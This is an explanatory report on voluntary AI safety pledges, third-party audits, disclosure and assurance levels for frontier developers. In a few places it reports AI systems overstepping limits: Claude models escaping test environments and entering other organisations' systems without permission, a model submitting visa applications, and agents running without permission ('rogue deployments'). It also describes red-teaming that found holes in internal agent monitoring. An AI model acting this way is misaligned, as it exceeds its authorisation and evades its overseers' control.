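# Self-regulation by AI developers through third-party audits, transparency commitments and user consent

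## What self-regulation means and why developers adopt it

Self-regulation means rules that companies set for their own conduct, alone or jointly, without a legal duty to do so. In artificial intelligence it mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers have promised to let outsiders audit their safety work, to publish how they train and deploy their models, and to ask users before training on their data. These are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that much of global AI policy centres on voluntary steps that large companies take on the advice of public bodies.

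### From company policy to binding law

The simplest form of self-regulation is a company's own policy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy rested on if-then commitments, under which the company was to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated level of capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic can revise the policy itself and has done so several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

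Under a joint industry code, several firms accept the same rules. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, reviewed 23 consumer-protection schemes in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), which uses "self-regulation" in this collective sense. One of its cases is the age-rating system for American video games. The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

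Sometimes a government asks for the promise. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory forms* uses the term quasi-regulation for cases where the state presses businesses to comply but enacts no explicit rule. In its example, three Australian internet providers agreed to block a list of child-abuse addresses when the government was proposing to make such filtering mandatory. The commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 also fit this description. So does the accord that six companies signed there on 29 September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

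Co-regulation goes a step further by letting a public authority enforce rules that industry writes or applies. Australian broadcasters, for instance, draft content codes under a broadcasting statute, and the national regulator monitors the codes and handles complaints that the broadcasters don't resolve. Binding law is at the far end of the range. Examples include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

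The boundaries between types of regulation are not sharp. The Australian commission concedes that its example of pure self-regulation, the advertising industry's code, might equally count as quasi-regulation, because the government might have stepped in if the code had not existed.

### What outsiders cannot see

All these arrangements respond to what economists call information asymmetry. A developer knows what data it trained on, which tests its model failed and how well it guards its systems, while users, customers and governments mostly know only what the developer tells them. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems that follow. A customer choosing between suppliers cannot tell which ones are careful, and after choosing one, cannot tell whether it is keeping to the agreement.

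Whether a system treats groups of people fairly is what Cihon and colleagues call a credence attribute. A single user can hardly judge it, but an organised outsider can by collecting many observations, at some expense. Whether the company tested a model thoroughly before release is a "Potemkin" attribute, which outsiders cannot judge without inside information, however long they look. Much of what developers promise about safety and data concerns Potemkin attributes.

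The asymmetry also hurts careful developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of adverse selection, in which responsible companies pay for safety while less cautious rivals make similar claims and spend less. If buyers cannot tell the claims apart, the responsible companies do not earn back what they spent.

### Promise, observation, consequence

A promise can close this gap only if it is specific enough for a breach to be identified, people outside the company can observe whether it is kept, and the company loses something by breaking it. The OECD's review gives similar conditions, tracing a scheme's success to the strength of the commitments, the share of the industry that joins, the firms' adherence and the consequences of falling short. Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, a 2026 economic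 model of companies that sell AI to other businesses, treats visible compliance, verifiable evidence and real reduction of harm as separate goals. In its analysis, accountability requires both evidence and the power to act on it, because a customer who cannot easily switch suppliers monitors less, and penalties that depend on evidence then give the supplier too little reason to reduce harm.

Audits are meant to provide outside observation of developers. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to non-public information. The auditor might inspect a model's internals, read governance records and interview staff. This access lets the auditor check the Potemkin attributes, which outside testing cannot reveal.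 But an audit needs a meaningful standard to measure against, and auditors cannot fine anyone, so any consequences have to come from those who rely on the findings, whether the board, a customer, an insurer or sometimes a regulator.

Disclosure means that the developer publishes an account of its conduct for anyone to read, often in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Any consequences then come from readers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012) describes disclosure rules as a way to create pressure from consumers or shareholders, and voluntary disclosure works the same way. Its main weakness is that the company reports on itself. Brundage and colleagues add that many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so they do not think transparency alone can justify trust.

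Consent lets individual users hold a company accountable. The company promises to train on a person's conversations only on terms that the person has accepted, and anyone who dislikes the terms can refuse, withdraw or leave. But users cannot inspect the training set to check whether a refusal had any effect, so they depend on an audit or honest disclosure to show that the company respected their choice.

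### What a developer gains by binding itself

Reputation is the most familiar motive. Firms in the OECD's case studies used joint codes to set themselves apart from competitors or to raise confidence in a whole industry. A published policy can also impose discipline inside the company. Anthropic (2026) says its own policy made safeguards a requirement for launching a model and so pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

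Business customers and insurers may require audits rather than rely on a developer's reputation. Miles Brundage, lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects large companies to want audits before they build on a model and insurers to make audits a condition of cover (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Some insurers now exclude AI-related harms altogether because they cannot estimate them, and standardised audit findings would give them a basis for setting prices. These forecasts come from people who want auditing to spread. Brundage founded an institute to promote it, and a specialist AI insurer is among the donors.

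Legal exposure is another reason to adopt audits. Courts have not settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model. A developer or customer could defend itself with records showing that it followed a recognised audit procedure, and might face harder questions without them. Kahn notes that a publicly traded developer could face shareholder suits if it had skipped audits and its share price fell after a failure.

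Companies may also regulate themselves to avoid stricter legislation. The OECD found that they have frequently set up self-regulatory schemes in response to a threat of government rules, which can be more costly and less flexible. Neil Malhotra, a political economist, wrote for Stanford GSB (2019) that firms may go beyond what the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that stricter law is unnecessary. A company may instead hope to shape the law. Anthropic wanted its policy to become a model for other developers and for legislators. The company itself reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also says the principles behind such frameworks helped inform early AI policy as governments in California, New York and the European Union began to require them.

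### What pulls the other way

Cost is the most obvious deterrent to self-regulation. An audit takes staff time and money, and it costs more when the auditor has to reach a higher level of confidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 proposal for stricter standards of evidence in safety work, points out that a laboratory that moves first pays for documentation and hostile checking of its own claims, but gets nothing back if competitors do not follow.

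Developers keep secrets partly out of self-interest and partly out of prudence. They already withhold details of how their models might assist a chemical or biological attack, since publishing them could help an attacker. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a subtler risk. A laboratory that has verified a dangerous capability can warn those who would defend against it, but a rival can also use the warning to infer how far the research has come. If the evidence of danger implies a strong enough competitive threat, the rival speeds up at least some of the time. Subsidies for reporting would bring more warnings and also make each one more likely to speed up the rival. Voluntary warnings still lower the expected risk when a laboratory's only reason to speak is to prevent a shared accident, because it will speak only if the warning does more good than the faster race does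 harm.

Competition can also lead a developer to drop a promise it has already made. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, records that the company dropped its commitment to pause development but did not lower its existing safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's reasoning from the policy that if one company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

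The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives that worry some support. In the model, laboratories do not keep a voluntary pledge to slow down. Audits that made safety research more productive would reduce risk, but laboratories would race faster as the danger fell, which would undo 26 to 34 per cent of the gain.

### The general case for and against

Supporters of self-regulation argue that it can adapt faster than law. Governments change rules through long procedures, while an industry can amend its own code as soon as its members agree. When Anthropic wrote its policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces; by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks in many steps. A statute drafted for the earlier systems would have missed most of these abilities. Supporters also point to developers' knowledge of the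 technology. Brundage and colleagues, who favour private auditors under public oversight, say that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise, and the people who have it often work for the developers.

Voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and apply one approach across countries with different legal systems. Firms may obey a rule more willingly if they helped write it, according to the OECD, and the industry carries most of the cost of policing it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four political settings for governing AI models in use, finds that self-regulation has a technical advantage in monitoring a model's written reasoning, but rates it the weakest of the four settings overall.

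Critics of self-regulation see a conflict of interest. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that laboratories design the commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria for judging themselves. They can also revise all three unilaterally. The same companies are trying to release products quickly, which puts pressure on their safety staff to narrow tests or approve a launch early. Developers also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Penalties are weak as well. A company can sign a pledge and carry out half of it, or none, and no public body can use the pledge to make it delay or withdraw a model. Firms that never sign avoid the expense of complying and may still benefit if the pledge keeps regulation away.

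The last objection is that voluntary promises displace law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials in the United States. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. On this view, a weak pledge is most useful to the firms behind it when participation is wide, which supporters count as a success. However, Dana and Nadler (2019) found in two studies that announcements of better corporate practice can increase public support for legislation.

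## How joint pledges are written and what they leave open

Leading AI developers have made four broad joint pledges since 2023. All are voluntary, and governments hosted or joined each one. The pledges differ most in how much an outsider can check and in whether they set deadlines.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promise | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; 16 companies by July 2024 | Test models, protect them and report on them | None |
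| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 at first, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East; 20 later | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | February 2025 for the framework |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up four layers of control, including an external audit | None at signing; deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 came later |
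| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Allow outside testing and share alerts about serious incidents | None |

### Eight promises in 2023

Seven companies made the first of these pledges at President Biden's White House on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

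The companies made eight promises. They would let internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They would also develop watermarks or similar tools to identify AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks such as bias, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

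Some of these are much easier to check than others. The reporting promise covers every significant public release within the pledge's scope, and the text lists what a report should contain, including the safety tests the company ran and the model's main limitations. Anyone can look for the report and compare it with the list. By contrast, a company could claim to prioritize research on societal risks whether it assigned three people to the work or three hundred. The companies committed only to "work toward" sharing information.

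The scope clause narrows the pledge further by limiting promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier. The text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models at that frontier. It is unclear whether the threshold stayed at its July 2023 level or was meant to rise with each new release. If it rose, a company whose new model only matched a competitor's best would not have to report on it.

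The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. They set no dates, appointed nobody to monitor compliance and agreed on no penalty. Two years later, Wang and colleagues had to devise their own scoring scheme to measure compliance.

### Thresholds and a deadline in Seoul

The governments of Britain and South Korea announced the second pledge on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. Its signers were a more international group than those of the first, and included Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

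Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It was also to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company committed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below these thresholds.

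This is the strongest promise in any of the four joint pledges, but its force depends on the threshold, which each company sets for itself. The text provides for input from trusted outsiders, including home governments "as appropriate", but gives none of them a veto. It also contains no procedure for settling disputes about compliance. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development, no body was responsible for deciding whether the new policy was compatible with what the company had promised in Seoul.

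The signers also promised to be open about how they carried out the pledge, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Again, the company decides when these exceptions apply. An outsider could check without help whether a framework existed by February 2025, which was not possible for most of the promises in the 2023 text.

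### A voluntary review by government

President Trump signed an executive order on AI model testing on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after he had postponed a ceremony for a similar one, as O'Brien reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The order also directs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of federal information systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

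The main change for developers was a 30-day review window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. If an agency found a serious weakness near the end of the window, it could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the framework gave it no power to require a delay.

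Government reviewers can draw on classified intelligence, but their review reassures the public only if someone discloses the review and its outcome. Otherwise, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company skipped a voluntary review or both sides kept it confidential.

### The September 2026 accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The title reflects an executive order of the same day that directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

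Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
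2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the teams and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

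Recent events prompted the words about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own test incidents.

The design resembles the way large companies control their accounts. Managers maintain the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm gives its opinion and a board committee hears from all three. In accounting, though, law and professional standards specify what the auditor examines. The accord's signers agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so external auditors had no common standard to apply when it was signed. The accord also has no counterpart to the Seoul promise to withhold a model. If the auditor reports that a control has failed, the board committee should ensure it is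 fixed, but nothing in the four layers requires the company to delay the release until then.

Zuckerberg, one of the signers, drafted the text. He had the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

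Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch, but neither company signed, although both had signed earlier pledges in 2023 and in Seoul. The accord contains promises only by its signers, so it does not cover these two large American developers or any company based abroad.

There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", arguing that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong and that the signers would police one another, as Scribner, Mills and Curi report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). That pressure may work for a visible failure, such as a model that breaks into somebody else's network. It is less likely to work for a weak internal team or a superficial audit, which competitors cannot see any better than the public can. Johnson described the document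 more modestly, as a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations".

### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

On 4 October the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, chairs it. The Force can draw attention, ask companies for information and negotiate deadlines, but Congress has given it no statutory authority to fine a developer or stop a model. Some of its members lead agencies that do have legal powers, including the trade commission, which can act against deceptive business practices.

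A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman whom Gold cites in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). In its first action, the Force told laboratories to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", a line that Stan quotes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). No statute backs the warning, so its effect depends on what the president or the member agencies choose to do.

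The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

Dates for the accord followed on 3 December, when the Force met the six signers, and the White House published them that evening. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists them in full. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" for an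 independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

These dates improve on the September text, under which a company could have postponed every layer indefinitely and still claimed to comply. From 1 January, anyone can ask the six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain why, while its competitors may already have one.

The order of the deadlines is awkward. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so it may start without a finished standard for the controls it is to assess. The board committee has the same target date as the standards, so it might review compliance with rules only a few days old. The standards are also internal, so each company could write its own, and the six sets need not be equally strict.

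Stan points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. If the Force's own 120 days run from the charter's adoption, they end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. By then the Force could have counted contracts and collected roadmaps, but it is unlikely to have seen many completed audits.

### The Paris Call

A separate group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

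The words "where appropriate" weaken the testing promise more than the missing deadline does. A company that allows no outside tests can reply that none were appropriate, and a critic would have to refute that before showing a breach. The promise to share alerts is potentially firmer because a serious incident is an event with a date. But someone still has to judge which incidents are serious, and the developer is usually the first to know about them.

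OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft only the Paris Call. The United States and China did not join the Paris Call, although most frontier developers are based in one or the other. A company that operates worldwide may therefore have promised an external audit under one pledge and nothing under the other.

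### What it takes to know that a company has hired an auditor

The promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December is among the most concrete in any of the four pledges. Suppose that one of the six companies announces on 30 December that it has done so. To judge whether it has kept its word, a reader would need to know:

- who the auditor is and when the two sides signed the contract, since a company might otherwise point to outside testers it has used for years;
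- what ties the auditor has to the company, because the accord calls for independence and the December dates add no test of it;
- whether the task is to assess the company's controls or only to test a model, a distinction that the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" blurs;
- which models the work covers, and whether it extends to training and internal use as well as to products already on sale;
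- which standard the auditor will apply, given that the company's own minimum standards may not exist until the end of January;
- what the auditor may see, including internal records, staff and models that the company has not released;
- when the auditor will report, and whether anyone outside the company will learn the result.

The public terms settle little of this. They set a deadline for hiring and make the board committee a recipient of the auditor's reports. A reader could learn the rest only if the company or the auditor chose to publish it.

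Two hypothetical companies show how much room the accord leaves for interpretation. The first pays a consultancy to spend two weeks attacking one chatbot's filters and send the findings to the board. The second gives an audit firm access to its training records, incident logs and unreleased models, asks for a report by June and promises to publish a summary. Both have hired an outsider by the deadline. The second has clearly done what the accord describes. The first could claim the same, and a critic would have to dispute that by appealing to the accord's purpose, because the December wording mentions only the hiring.

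Such a thin requirement can be defended. A company has to engage an auditor before it can settle the details of an audit, and the four weeks between the meeting and the deadline left little time to negotiate access to some of the industry's most closely guarded systems. The scope of a narrow early contract can also be widened later. That is a reason to judge the promise again once the auditors report, so the lack of a completion date matters more.

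### The accord as a first step

Supporters don't present the accord as a complete system. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, welcomes the accord as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

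Some pledges have later become legal requirements. Three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and red-teaming results to the government. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which was the central promise made in Seoul.

But the same history shows that this progression is fragile. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Congress has still not passed a statute to replace the 2023 pledge, which its signers meant to last until regulation arrived. Duball calls the new accord a stopgap too, with Congress at an impasse and Trump opposed to federal legislation. Speaker Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology and an "elusive" consensus had made the House's earlier recommendations on AI obsolete. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’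 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the day of the signing. The accord would therefore become federal law only if its sponsors changed their minds or were overruled.

Some critics think the approach itself is wrong. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

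Criticism has also come from inside the industry. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft proposes combining a company's own tests with independent assessment and government testing, and making the government testing mandatory before the most advanced models are released. The first two elements overlap with the accord that Microsoft did not sign. The third would replace the voluntary review of June 2026 with a legal requirement, under standards that governments set.

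## How a third-party audit of an AI developer works

The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" as its outside check, although auditors and evaluators do different work. An audit combines evaluation and verification. Brundage and colleagues use evaluation for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it, and verification for confirming whether a particular claim is true.

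Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. An evaluator might attack the chatbot for a week and count how often a harmful answer gets through. An outsider verifying the claim would need the developer's own test questions and results to check whether the figure is 99. An auditor would do both, and would also find out whether the test questions resemble what an attacker would ask, whether the same filter runs in every product, and who in the company can switch it off.

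Third parties have so far mostly done evaluations. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and concluded that frontier auditing, in the full sense they give the term, did not yet exist, and that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users.

### The steps of an audit

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The reason for the audit and a list of the company's models, systems and sites | A written statement of what the auditor will and will not examine |
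| Criteria | The company's policies, the law and industry practice | Specific statements to confirm or refute |
| Access | An agreement on what the auditor may see, where and for how long | Accounts, documents and time with staff |
| Evidence | Tests, records and interviews | A record that another auditor could retrace |
| Findings | The evidence, compared with the criteria | Conclusions, with their assumptions and degree of confidence |
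| Developer's response | A draft of the findings | Corrections, fixes and requests for redaction |
| Published report | The final findings | A full version for the board and a public version |
| Repeat | News of what has changed | A new audit, or withdrawal of the old conclusions |

An audit with a narrow scope can mislead readers even if every finding is accurate. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor may examine the flagship chatbot while the company runs a riskier model for one customer or for its own researchers. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test, so the product no longer behaves as it did when the auditor examined it. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software that lets it take many actions in a row. Strong security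 around the public product achieves little if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded training system, because the stolen copy runs without the product's filters.

They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can show unexplained use of computing power, which may point to an undisclosed training run. Auditing the whole company also covers models that staff use internally, sometimes long before customers can. METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, examined risks from internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It was concerned with "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without the developer's permission, and expected them to become substantially harder to stop within months.

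Audit criteria don't work when they are too vague for an auditor to show that a developer has failed them, or when the developer picks the ones it will pass. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors define their own measures as well as check the company's. A developer can also refuse or delay an auditor's request for access, or watch the auditor's tests and prepare for the next round. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors already do.

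A review from May 2026 shows how a developer's evidence can be flawed. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

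Much of the material in such a review comes from the developer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists documents carried over from an earlier exercise, including a report with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor who only reads such documents may miss whatever the developer left out. Auditors can also gather evidence by attacking a system directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with an employee of the research group Redwood Research, also found a number of vulnerabilities.

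The main danger in interpreting audit findings is treating a lack of evidence of harm as proof of safety. METR's May review avoided this by separating the conclusion from the support for it, a distinction that a simple pass or fail would have hidden. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

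A developer needs a chance to correct factual mistakes in an audit report, but may also use it to soften the conclusions. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it drafted a summary, let Anthropic review and edit it, and approved the final version for the system card. Readers of that version cannot tell whether Anthropic changed anything. METR was more open about its May review, publishing the original alongside an updated version in which it anticipated corrections by Anthropic. It described the differences in an appendix and advised readers to use the original.

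The public version of a report may leave out the evidence readers most need. In October 2026, Anthropic set new terms for a METR team working inside the company. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language report for InternetUA (2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the content. Readers can also expect too much of a report. Brundage and colleagues note that many people believe a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is more than auditors undertake to show.

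Even an accurate report goes out of date, so someone has to withdraw or replace it. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Their verdicts varied with the argument under review, so a single favourable review would have been a poor guide to the series. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear. Two months later, METR judged the case on automated research inadequate.

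### What each kind of access can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and the gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

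A black-box tester has to guess which prompts might cause a failure, and a million harmless answers don't rule out a trigger phrase that nobody tried. A tester with access to the model's gradients can search far more efficiently by calculating which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Documents help the auditor decide where to look.

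*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit because it supplies concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice. The same test also works on models with very different internals, the auditor can invent new cases, and the developer exposes fewer secrets. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. Whether the auditor needs more access depends on what the developer has claimed.

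| Access | Claims it can test | Claims it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Today's product refuses certain harmful requests | Unreleased models are safe; training followed the stated rules |
| Deeper model access: several versions, visible reasoning, filters off | The underlying model lacks a dangerous ability, or the filter blocks it | The model has no hidden behaviour that the test prompts fail to trigger |
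| Weights and internals | Strong attacks and further training do not bring out a suppressed ability | Staff follow the safety policy; no other models exist |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | The company followed its release procedure and acted on warnings | The records are complete, unless the auditor can check them independently |

METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without the companies' involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anyone with enough skill could have done the same. But for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access through a programming interface that displayed the model's reasoning. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

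Anthropic's new arrangement goes further. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, Syzov reports, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. A month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Teams described as embedded at two different developers could therefore have very different access.

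Giving auditors deeper access also gives thieves and spies another target. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, with legal liability for leaks. A more technical option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor where an auditor can test the model without seeing it or revealing the test to the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems outside normal production.

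### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust a finding. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What could still escape notice | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Achievable |
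| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems, safety records, logs and staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
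| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

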